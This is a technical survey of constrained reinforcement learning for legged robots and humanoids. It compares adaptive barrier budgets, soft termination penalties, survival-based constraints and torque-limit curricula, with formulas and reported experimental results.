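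The start of training is likely to be the hardest part on a humanoid. A random policy sometimes reaches the goal on a grid, but on a humanoid it falls almost immediately and scores zero under every budget. Training would need a reward for partial progress, or an earlier period without the constraint, to produce the successes that the rule depends on. One method for legged robots does not need these successes because it sets its limits from the current policy's cost.

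## Constraint limits that follow the policy: seven legged robots

A legged robot with an untrained policy falls, drags its feet and swings its joints out of range, so it violates many constraints from the start. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven robots in simulation and reset each constraint limit at every update, based on the policy's current performance. The limits began loose and tightened as the policy improved. Two of the robots then walked outdoors with the trained policies.

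Kim and colleagues wanted to save engineers from balancing ten or more reward terms by hand. They considered safe exploration unimportant because training took place in simulation. They made the constraint limits follow the policy because their optimization method cannot start from a policy that violates the constraints.

### A barrier that needs a feasible start

That method is interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, introduced. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective for each of the $K$ constraints:

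$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

The quantity inside the logarithm is the slack, the part of the budget $d_k$ that the policy has not used. As the slack shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no gain in reward can offset the penalty for reaching the limit. The constant $t$ determines how close to the limit the barrier starts to matter.

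During training, the barrier's slope, $1/(t \times \text{slack})$, sets the penalty for each extra unit of cost. With a budget of 1 and $t = 100$, this penalty is 0.01 at a cost of zero, 0.1 at a cost of 0.9 and 10 at a cost of 0.999. The slope plays the same role as the multiplier $\lambda$ in a Lagrangian method, but it depends only on the current slack and needs no separate learning rule.

A barrier also discourages costs that are well within the budget. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated agent to collect apples while picking up no more than one bomb per episode on average. IPO's policy picked up about 0.25 bombs per episode and CPO's about 1. Each earned almost as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart.

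This extra caution can reduce reward. Liu and colleagues derive a bound of $K/t$ on this loss, which would be 0.11 for $K = 11$ constraints and $t = 100$. However, their proof assumes that any policy with zero gradient is optimal, and a neural network can have many zero-gradient policies that are not.

The barrier is undefined if training starts with a policy that exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 1 and a random policy has a constraint value of 8, the barrier requires the logarithm of −7. Liu and colleagues' published procedure has no step for this case, even though their random policy picked up about 0.8 bombs in a task that they also ran with a limit of 0.1. One remedy is to pick a violated constraint, reduce its value, and repeat until the policy satisfies them all. Kim and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient with many constraints.

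### Setting the budget from the current cost

Their alternative, adaptive constraint thresholding, moves the budget to a point just beyond the current policy's cost. For constraint $k$ at update $i$, the budget is

$$d_k^i = \max\big(d_k,\ J_{C_k}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, d_k\big)$$

- $d_k$ is the target budget, which the designer wants the finished policy to meet.
- $J_{C_k}(\pi_i)$ is the cost of the current policy.
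- $\alpha\, d_k$ is a margin, set as a fraction of the target, that leaves the policy some slack.
- The maximum prevents the budget from falling below the target.

The table shows the rule for a target of 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Current cost | Cost plus margin | Budget for the next update | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The slack is always positive, so the logarithm is always defined. The schedule depends on the policy's performance but has no gate. The budget falls from 8.1 to 3.1 only because the policy has reduced its cost from 8 to 3. If the cost stays at 3, the budget stays at 3.1, and training can finish with the constraint still violated.

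The budget can also rise, because the rule doesn't depend on earlier budgets. While the policy is over its target, the slack is always $\alpha d_k$, so the barrier's slope at the current policy is $1/(t \alpha d_k)$. With $t = 100$, that is 0.1 in the table's first two rows. The barrier therefore pushes the cost down no harder when it is 8 than when it is 3. If an extra unit of cost would add more than 0.1 to the reward, the next update favours a higher cost, and the budget then rises too. The barrier limits the rise to less than 0.1 per update, to the extent that the cost estimates are accurate.

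The formula needs adjusting when the target is zero or negative. A target of zero leaves no margin, and a negative target puts the new budget below the current cost. The negative case matters for foot clearance, which Kim and colleagues express as a negative cost so that an upper bound on the cost becomes a lower bound on the clearance. If the target is −0.07 and the robot lifts its feet 5 cm, the cost is −0.05. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the new budget is −0.0514, which the current policy violates. Using the absolute value of $d_k$ in the margin would fix the negative case.

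Kim and colleagues also replaced IPO's use of PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older, related algorithm that checks each update before accepting it and tries a smaller one if the check fails. They replaced the separate networks that predict each constraint's future costs with a single network that has one output per constraint.

### Two kinds of constraint

A *probabilistic constraint* limits how often something undesirable happens. Its cost is an indicator that is zero when the robot is within the permitted range and positive otherwise. An *average constraint* limits the mean of a physical quantity, such as the speed at which a foot slides along the ground. Limiting average sliding speed works better than banning sliding because some sliding is unavoidable on a slippery surface.

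The designer specifies a limit per time step, $D_k$, and the algorithm converts it to a discounted budget, $d_k = D_k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.025 per step becomes a budget of 2.5. Only this budget, which sets how often violations are permitted, changes during training. Motor torque limits and joint ranges stay fixed.

The table lists the constraints and their costs under two finished policies in simulation. Raibo, a four-legged robot, served as the reference design, and Atlas has two legs.

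| Constraint | Type | Limit | Raibo | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Joint speed out of range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Joint torque out of range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Contact by any part except the feet | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Body height or tilt out of range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
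| Foot contact at the wrong time in the gait | Probabilistic | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Vertical, rolling and pitching motion | Average | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Sliding speed of feet on the ground | Average | 0.2 m/s (Atlas 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Peak foot clearance in each step | Average | At least 0.07 m (Atlas 0.15) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Height of the highest foot | Average | At most 0.11 m (Atlas 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
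| Left-right asymmetry | Average | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Only some of these limits protect the hardware. Others, such as gait timing and symmetry, describe how the engineer wants the robot to move.

The probabilistic limits are also looser than they may appear. Despite their name, they apply to the average cost per step, not to the risk per episode. Each joint outside its range adds 1/12 to a step's cost, so a robot with one joint out of range on 30% of steps would exactly meet the limit of 0.025.

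### Results in simulation and outdoors

The seven robots were Raibo, Hound, Go1, Mini-cheetah, Anymal B, Anymal C and Atlas. They weighed from 11 to 135 kg, and each had 12 actions. After 1.6 billion time steps, every robot met all 11 limits in simulation. At 100 decisions a second, that is about 185 days of experience. The simulator generated it in roughly a day on a computer with one graphics card.

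Kim and colleagues used the same $\alpha = 0.02$ and $t = 100$ for every robot. Apart from an automatic correction for mass, the only reward weight they adjusted between robots was the one on torque. They also changed some limits, such as the required foot clearance, to suit each robot's size and shape.

Kim and colleagues first trained a *teacher* policy under the moving budgets, letting it observe simulator data such as friction and the shape of the ground. A *student* policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors. The policies that walked outdoors were students, so the constraints affected them only through their teachers' behaviour.

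The real-world tests used Raibo and Mini-cheetah. Raibo ran over grass at 2 m/s and climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all far below the limit of 0.025. The sensors could not directly measure the quantities that the other constraints limit, so the results for those constraints come only from simulation.

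The constraints appear to have reduced Raibo's performance very little. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a conventional controller that had 12 hand-tuned reward terms and no constraints. When both used the same exponential formula to reward following velocity commands, the average tracking error was 0.367 with constraints and 0.359 without. The constrained controller used slightly less torque.

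### How much the moving budget contributed

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the moving budget. Kim and colleagues ran an ablation of the shared cost network, which earned similar reward to separate networks with a tenth as many parameters, but they did not train a version with fixed budgets. That version would need another way to handle the infeasible first policy, because the barrier cannot start from an infeasible policy.

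The closest comparison is with penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O), which penalizes a policy in proportion to how far it exceeds a constraint limit and applies no penalty within the limit. Because this penalty is defined for every policy, P3O does not need limits that follow the policy. On Raibo, its total reward was −0.271, compared with −0.242 for Kim and colleagues' method, where closer to zero is better. For crossing difficult terrain, P3O scored 0.781 and Kim and colleagues' method scored 0.811.

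P3O's policy also ended up right at several limits, while the barrier method's policy kept a margin. Kim and colleagues attribute both differences to the barrier, which keeps pushing costs down after the policy has met its limits. P3O still learned to walk over rough terrain, so the comparison gives no evidence that a robot needs loose limits to discover walking. The moving budget is best understood as a way to make the barrier usable.

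Kim and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and $t$ on Raibo.

| $t$ | $\alpha$ | Vertical, rolling and pitching motion (limit 0.35) | Foot sliding (limit 0.2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The slope formula accounts for most of this pattern. Multiplying either $\alpha$ or $t$ by ten makes the barrier ten times weaker for a policy over its target, and both changes left body motion about equally far above its limit. In these two runs, the budget followed the policy and settled above the target.

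Reducing $t$ to 10 made the policy conservative, so it met every limit by a wide margin but followed velocity commands less well. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.002 hardly changed the final policy, because $\alpha$ stops mattering once the costs are well within their targets. It did make updates smaller early in training, when TRPO rejected larger ones for exceeding the tighter budgets.

Terrain is another confounding factor, because it became harder during training whenever the policy performed well at the current level. Harder ground can raise costs, and the rule then loosens the budgets. Keeping the terrain fixed would show how the budgets behave without this effect.

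In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) tested a version of IPO with fixed budgets. They trained a simulated Anymal C to walk on flat ground with its joint speeds below 6 radians per second. With a budget of 0.1, the policy received a reward of 24.67 and averaged 1.33 violations per episode. Halving the budget reduced the reward by 10%, to 22.19, but did not reduce violations, which averaged 1.69. Ordinary PPO received a reward of 24.96 but averaged 533 violations per episode.

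The fixed barrier therefore worked, but its results depended on the budget. Lee and colleagues chose a version of P3O for their experiments on a real wheeled-legged robot. It had earned a reward of 24.13 with 0.49 violations per episode under a budget of zero from the start. They suggest that Kim and colleagues' scheduling might improve IPO, but they did not test this.

These results provide little evidence about moving budgets, although later work sometimes uses similar figures to criticize IPO in general. For example, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports that a quadruped trained with IPO had about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes, the same rate as in Lee and colleagues' fixed-budget experiment.

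### What later work kept and replaced

Later researchers have mostly kept writing physical limits as constraints, but have found other ways to handle a policy that starts outside them. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2024) changes the barrier function. The function equals $\log z$ when $z$, the distance inside a limit, is greater than a small number $\delta$. Closer to the limit and beyond it, the function becomes a quadratic penalty. With $\delta = 0.1$, a robot exactly at the limit scores about −3.8 and one 0.1 past it about −6.3, so the penalty stays finite and still pushes the robot back.

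With this barrier in the reward, the 45 kg robot HOUND galloped at 4.67 m/s. Earlier work in trajectory optimization used the same function but gradually reduced $\delta$ to make the barrier stricter. Kim, Lee and Park removed this staging and kept $\delta$ constant because that worked well enough. Halving or doubling $\delta$ made no noticeable difference to how well the robot followed velocity commands.

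Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, used an optimizer to enforce torque and joint limits, so the policy does not have to learn them. The policy proposes joint positions for their six-legged robot, and the optimizer then calculates torques that respect the limits. Engineers can add further constraints, such as limits on foot slip, after training. The approach requires a model of the robot's dynamics. *CaT* (2024) instead ends training episodes at random when the robot violates a constraint.

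*LOCU* (2026) converts per-step limits into budgets using the same factor as the 2023 method, $1/(1-\gamma)$. It does this for two simulated robots, the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged Laikago, with constraints that include a maximum body tilt of 15 degrees and a minimum height.

Work on humanoids has moved away from the logarithmic barrier. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) object that the barrier needs additions such as adaptive budgets to train from an infeasible start. Their penalty begins at 70% of a limit and remains bounded. In simulation, their policy exceeded its limit on leg and waist acceleration on 0.16% of steps, compared with 3.22% for their reproduction of IPO. Their method also set separate limits for the upper and lower body, so the improvement does not come from the penalty alone.

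In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose a Lagrangian method for BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid, after finding that IPO was sensitive to the weight on its barrier. With a low weight, the policy did not meet the energy budget, and with a high weight it met the budget but episodes were shorter. When they added three constraints from earlier work on quadrupeds, bringing the total to five, episodes became shorter with all three methods they tried, including their own.

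The policy controlled only BRUCE's ten leg joints, two fewer than on each of the seven earlier robots, so the number of joints does not explain that failure. Huang and colleagues point to the small area under a humanoid's feet, which leaves fewer ways to move without falling. Yet the simulated Atlas also has two legs, and it met 11 limits with moving budgets. The two robots had different limits and training set-ups, and Huang and colleagues did not test moving budgets on BRUCE.

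## Penalties for violations that rise during training: the Solo-12 quadruped

Kim and colleagues moved each constraint limit so that the current policy always satisfied it. In *CaT*, Elliot Chane-Sane, Pierre-Alexandre Leziart and colleagues introduced Constraints as Terminations, which keeps the limits fixed and starts with a mild penalty for exceeding them. When the robot violates a constraint, it loses a fraction of all the reward it could earn from then on. For most constraints, the largest possible fraction rises from 5% to 25% during training. They first applied the method to Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints.

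### How a violation cuts off reward

At every time step the method calculates a termination probability $\delta$, which is zero if the robot is within all its limits. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} (1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\, r_t\Big]$$

The product is the probability that the robot is still earning reward at step $t$. Only the reward ends; the simulated robot keeps moving after a violation and can learn to recover from it. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and the predicted future reward by $1-\delta$ instead of drawing random numbers to decide when to stop. This takes a few extra lines of code in PPO, whereas the barrier method and P3O also have to train networks to predict future costs.

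The termination probability depends on the worst current violation:

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\, \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

- $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it is within the limit.
- $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest recent violation of that limit.
- $p_i^{\max}$ is the maximum termination probability, which the designer sets.

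After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates the running estimate with a moving average, where $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau) \max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+$$

A batch for Solo-12 contained 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, so the newest term came from the worst of about 98,000 steps. Chane-Sane and colleagues found that training was slightly less stable when they used the batch maximum directly.

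The constraints fall into two groups. *Hard constraints*, which cover collisions of the knees or body and excessive force on a foot, have $p^{\max} = 1$ throughout training. *Soft constraints* cover everything else, and their $p^{\max}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

Suppose Solo-12's torque limit is 3 N·m, the largest recent excess is 2 N·m, and one joint now delivers 4 N·m. The excess is 1 N·m, half the recent maximum. At the start of training, $\delta$ is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the robot keeps 97.5% of its reward from that step onwards. By the end, $\delta$ is 0.125 and it keeps 87.5%. The losses compound if the violation continues. The last column of the table gives the discounted total for a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ and commits the same violation at every step, compared with 100 for a robot that commits none.

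| Constraint | $p^{\max}$ | $\delta$ | Reward kept after one violation | Total if the violation continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, start of training | 0.05 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 28.1 |
| Soft, end of training | 0.25 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 6.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |

As the last row shows, even a hard constraint removes all future reward only when the violation reaches the recent maximum. If the violation is recorded as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, every collision reaches that maximum.

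The penalty for a given violation also rises because the policy's largest violations shrink as it improves, which lowers $c_i^{\max}$. If the largest recent excess was 10 N·m early in training, the same 1 N·m excess would have given a $\delta$ of only 0.005. By the time the largest excess has fallen to 2 N·m and $p^{\max}$ has reached 0.25, $\delta$ is 25 times as large, although the torque limit is still 3 N·m. The clock-driven rise in $p^{\max}$ and the policy's improvement each contribute a factor of five.

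Taking the maximum over constraints instead of adding them up keeps the penalty manageable when there are many. Solo-12 had more than 60 constraint terms, because each joint and foot has its own. If 60 violations each ended the reward independently with probability 0.025, the robot would keep only 22% of its reward after one step, compared with 97.5% under the maximum. However, the robot gains nothing immediately from correcting a lesser violation while a worse one continues.

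### Soft terminations compared with hard ones

Besides torque, the soft constraints limited joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in the commands. Others governed style, such as keeping the body within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of level and having two feet on the ground while walking.

Chane-Sane and colleagues first trained policies to follow velocity commands on flat ground in simulation. They compared their method with three alternatives, using four seeds for each:

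- **Hard constraints only** sets $p^{\max} = 1$ for every constraint.
- **The early-terminated Markov decision process (ET-MDP)** is an approach that Hao Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022. Any violation, however small, ends all future reward.
- **N-P3O** is a reproduction of P3O that borrows techniques from the earlier legged-robot work of Kim, Lee and their colleagues.

The last column shows how often at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

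| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints only | 0 | Not applicable |
| ET-MDP | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593.2 ± 49.5 | 8% ± 1% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 ± 5.8 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

Both strict methods failed completely. An untrained robot with more than 60 limits is always violating at least one, so under ET-MDP it never earns any reward to learn from. Soft termination keeps most of the reward and removes more of it for larger violations, so even a clumsy policy earns some reward it can learn from.

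The comparison with N-P3O is less direct. N-P3O had trouble converging with the full set of constraints, so Chane-Sane and colleagues turned its limits on foot timing and ground contacts into rewards and grouped similar constraints together. Their own method handled all the terms separately. It also earned 15% more reward with far fewer torque violations, so it did not reduce violations by performing the task less well.

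None of these runs isolates the effect of the rising schedule. The two strict methods show that a constant $p^{\max}$ of 1 is too high, and N-P3O is a different algorithm altogether. Chane-Sane and colleagues report that raising $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 let the robot learn complex skills and enforced the limits more firmly later, but they give no results for a soft $p^{\max}$ held at 0.05 or 0.25. A constant 0.25 might have worked just as well. Even with a constant $p^{\max}$, the penalty for a given violation would still rise because $c_i^{\max}$ falls.

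### Stairs, a slope and a platform

For the tests on the real robot, Chane-Sane and colleagues trained policies for 20,000 updates, which took about 10 hours on one graphics card. The obstacles were a steep slope, a 24 cm platform and stairs, which the robot climbed forwards and sideways. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position, and a computer used that position to work out the height of the ground around the robot. Four policies, trained from different seeds, each attempted every obstacle ten times.

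In the first of three versions tested on Solo-12, the robot earned reward for following velocity commands, and the style constraints switched off on rough ground. The second version kept the style constraints on everywhere. The third treated following velocity commands as another constraint.

| Obstacle | Commands as reward | Style constraints always on | Commands as constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
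| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 40% | 85% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 30% | 95% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 17.5% | 85% |
| Average success | 79.4% | 34.4% | 90.6% |
| Average time over the torque limit | 0.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

These results measure conservatism unusually directly. Keeping the style constraints on everywhere reduced average success by 45 percentage points, and the robot exceeded its torque limit more often. Climbing the platform requires the robot to tilt its body, which the style constraints discourage. Switching them off on rough ground depends on the terrain, not training time, so it is not staging in the usual sense. A schedule that ended with those constraints fully enforced on every surface would have the same problem.

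The version with commands as constraints moved more boldly. On the sideways stairs, the version with commands as rewards often stood still, possibly because this kept it within its limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues did not test N-P3O or a constant $p^{\max}$ on the obstacles.

### Later robots, and a failure

Other researchers adopted the method within about a year. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies it to Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet, with training in simulation and transfer to the real robot. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the same formula for $\delta$.

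Later work on a lunar robot used almost the same schedule. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back, giving it 18 joints in total. The policy had to walk over rough ground in lunar gravity and bring the end of the arm to a target position and orientation. For soft constraints, they raised $p^{\max}$ linearly from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training and then held it there, to stop the policy from settling on overly cautious behaviour early on. They credit this schedule to Dadiotis, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic object goal pushing with mobile manipulators through model-free constrained reinforcement learning*, although Solo-12's soft constraints had already used the same two values.

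They compared the full set of constraints with a policy trained under the hard constraints alone. The table gives the share of each episode that the robot spent in violation, averaged over 5,000 simulated robots on easy ground.

| Soft constraint | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Speed of the body | 11.58% | 22.66% |
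| Leg joints far from their usual angles | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Sliding feet | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The arm still reached its targets with an average error of 3.22 cm. The robot never violated the hard constraints, which covered falls, collisions and heavy foot impacts, in those 5,000 episodes. These comparisons again remove constraints without changing the schedule, so they don't test whether using 25% from the start would have done worse.

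The robot still sometimes exceeded the speed limit because the constraint was soft. The limit was 0.25 m/s and an episode lasted 10 seconds, so the robot could travel at most 2.5 metres without exceeding it, which was the distance to the farthest targets. A policy that always obeyed the limit would have failed to reach some of them in time, and with $p^{\max}$ capped at 25%, reaching them was worth the reward lost by going slightly too fast. Soft constraints strongly discourage violations but don't rule them out, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to use another method.

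Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that combining terminations with penalties can reward violations. Suppose a movement earns 1 for the task but loses 3 for using too much power, a net reward of −2. If the robot also violates a soft constraint with $\delta = 0.25$, the net reward rises to −1.5. At the start of the schedule, when $\delta$ is at most 0.05, the gain would be no more than 0.1, so raising $p^{\max}$ makes the problem worse. Their solution is to make every term non-negative, so that a termination can only reduce the total. They replace the penalty for power $\psi$ with a reward of $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and shrinks towards zero as power rises.

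The moving scale $c_i^{\max}$ causes a different problem in tasks with several phases. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) simulates a spacecraft with two seven-joint arms that approaches a tumbling object, grips it and stops its rotation. Violations of the same limit may be large during the approach and small but important during the grip. Suppose the largest recent position error was 1 metre over the limit during the approach. An error 1 cm over the limit during the grip then gives a $\delta$ of only 0.0025, even with $p^{\max}$ at 0.25. The schedule can't compensate, because it changes $\delta$ by a factor of five at most.

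To fix this, they split the constraint into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. If the largest excess during contact is 2 cm, the same 1 cm error gives a $\delta$ of 0.125. The finished policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, and an ablation with a single constraint failed as they had predicted.

Constraints as Terminations has also failed on a robot with as many actions as Solo-12. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained Tachyon 3, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, to stand up from random starting poses. They expressed the whole task as constraints, most of which applied only to the robot's final pose. With five seeds, neither Constraints as Terminations nor a Lagrangian version of PPO learned the task, but two Lagrangian methods based on a different learning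 algorithm did.

The likely reason is the timing of the constraints. A termination on the last step of an episode can remove only that step's reward, so it barely penalizes earlier actions. In a pendulum experiment, both PPO-based methods failed when the constraint applied only at the final step. PPO may also have lacked data, since Ishihara and colleagues collected experience from one simulated robot at a time, compared with 4,096 for Solo-12.

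### Survival as the constraint, and a test of the ramp

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which constrained problem this kind of method solves. In their version, the robot keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its current and future reward at each step:

$$\alpha = \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i c_i\Big)$$

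Here $c_i$ is the size of violation $i$, and $\lambda$ is a penalty strength that the designer sets, not a Lagrange multiplier. Violations are summed, with a fixed scale for each constraint instead of the moving maximum.

Discounting has the same effect as stopping the robot at a random time $T$, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of stopping at step $t$. Let $B_T$ be 1 if the robot is still earning reward at that time and 0 otherwise. The constrained problem is then

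$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[B_T\, r_T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(B_T = 1) \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the required probability of survival. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to paying the robot for surviving. If the reward is 1 minus muscular effort, for instance, the 1 already provides this payment. A fixed penalty can then be enough, with no multiplier to adjust during training.

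Unlike a cost budget, a survival constraint does not limit total cost. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a policy that always accumulates 5 units of violation before time $T$ has a survival probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A second policy that accumulates none in 37% of episodes and 100 units in the rest has practically the same survival probability, but its average violation is about 63 units. A designer who cares about accumulated wear would also need a cost budget.

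In the main experiments, simulated human bodies learned to walk. The most complex body had 21 degrees of freedom and 90 muscles. The constraints covered walking speed, force on the feet, strain at the joints and the number of active muscles. $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million steps, then stayed constant. The comparison method, effort weight adaptation, changes the weight on effort throughout training according to the policy's performance. On the 90-muscle body, the two methods' best policies matched human walking about equally well, with scores of 62.9% and 64.6%. The survival method reached its best score after 21 million steps, while effort weight adaptation took 90 million, and the survival method's training was steadier.

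Milosevic and colleagues also ran the ablation that the Solo-12 experiments lacked. On a smaller body with 16 DoF and 22 muscles, they removed the ramp and used the final $\lambda$ from the start. Early training changed somewhat, but the eventual results were nearly the same. Constant values from 0.05 to 1.0 also led to similar final behaviour. There is reason in theory to expect this, because if training converges, the best policy depends only on the final $\lambda$. A ramp can matter only by steering the learner towards a good policy it would otherwise miss.

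However, the test was easy for a constant penalty because the only constraint was a minimum walking speed. Results were less consistent on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, where the ramp raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.9 over the first half of training. The table compares the ramp with two constant values of $\lambda$, listing reward, with cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | Ramp from 0 to 0.9 | Constant 0.05 | Constant 0.5 |
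|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running within a speed limit) | 2,608 (0.2) | 2,918 (2.2) | 2,766 (0.3) |
| PointGoal (reaching a goal past hazards) | 25.6 (57.6) | −0.3 (22.9) | −0.1 (69.4) |

On HalfCheetah, the constant values gave slightly more reward and kept the cost well within the limit. On PointGoal, the robot learned to reach goals with the ramp but earned almost no reward with either constant value. Supporters of staging would predict this kind of benefit, but the ramp-trained policy was still over the cost limit after a million steps. After three million, it met the limit on average, with a reward of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3.

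PointGoal is also sensitive to other settings. With the ramp in place, fixing the parameter that controls random exploration reduced the reward to −0.7. This comparison included no constant $\lambda$ above 0.5, so it does not show how a constant 0.9 would have performed.

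## Changing torque and joint limits: humanoids getting up and a hand catching

The Solo-12 method kept each limit fixed and changed how much a violation reduced the reward. Researchers who teach humanoids to get up often change the limits themselves. They give the simulated robot stronger motors or allow larger movements than the final policy may use, then tighten these limits once it can stand. Getting up is a good test of staging because a robot that faces strict limits from the start often never learns to do it.

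### Why standing up is hard to discover

Humanoids fall often, and most need help afterwards. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed human help after 25 of those falls.

They give several reasons why getting up is harder to learn than walking. A walking robot repeats the same leg movements, and its speed shows within a few tens of simulation steps whether it is making progress. Getting up has no repeating pattern, and the robot has to find a workable order for contacts that may involve its hands, elbows, knees or back. Progress is also uneven, because the torso may need to tilt down for seconds before it can rise, so a policy rewarded for being upright has to give up some of that reward first.

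Training therefore tends to settle on a partial solution, which *Learning to Get Up* (Tao, Gou and colleagues, 2022) found is usually some form of kneeling. A kneeling robot has already raised its head, and most small changes to its movement will make it topple and lose reward. *ReLoco* (2026) trains a single humanoid policy to walk, run and get up. A version trained on task rewards alone followed velocity commands more accurately than the other versions but failed every get-up test.

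Strong motors make the first success more likely. A robot with plenty of torque can throw itself upright with a crude push, while a weaker one has to bring its feet under its body, shift its weight over them and then straighten its legs. Random exploration is much more likely to produce the crude push, but a real robot's motors may be too weak for it.

### Weakening a simulated character

Tao and colleagues used this effect to animate a simulated human character, 1.5 m tall with 21 degrees of freedom. They wanted it to get up slowly and with little effort, as people usually do, without copying recorded human movement. They began each episode by dropping the limp character in a random pose from a height of 1.5 m.

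Training starts with torque limits based on human strength, such as 120 N·m for bending the hip and 80 N·m for the knee. At stage $i$ of the schedule, every joint's limit is

$$\tau^{\max}_i = 0.95^i \times \tau^{\max}_0$$

Ten reductions lower the hip torque limit to about 72 N·m and the knee limit to about 48 N·m. Every 20,000 simulation steps, the algorithm tests the policy on ten falls and lowers the limits if even the worst result reaches a total reward of 60. Each step earns at most 1, so reaching 60 takes at least the equivalent of 60 perfect steps, or 1.5 seconds of standing.

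Tao and colleagues did not know in advance how weak the character could become, so they used training to find out. Each stage may last up to 1.5 times as long as the previous one, within bounds of 300,000 and 800,000 steps, and training ends if the policy hasn't passed the test by then. This suits an animated character, because the animator can choose its strength. A policy for a real robot has to work within the limits of its actual motors, so a run that stops before reaching those limits has failed.

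Two details help the policy adapt to the reductions. First, the multiplier varies randomly around its current value from one episode to the next, with a spread of 0.04, so the policy gets some practice with the next stage's limits before they take effect. Second, a given output produces the same torque throughout training. This matters because Tao and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that stores and reuses old experience. If an output of 1 always meant "the most torque now allowed", an action stored early in training would correspond to a much weaker torque later. They instead shrink the range of outputs from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.95^i, 0.95^i]$.

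Tao and colleagues also ran a comparison that many experiments on staging lack, training policies with torque limits fixed at 60%, 50% or 40% of full strength from the start. These policies usually failed to discover any way of getting up. With the schedule, the limits fell below 60% on average over ten runs, and training was about as fast as at full strength.

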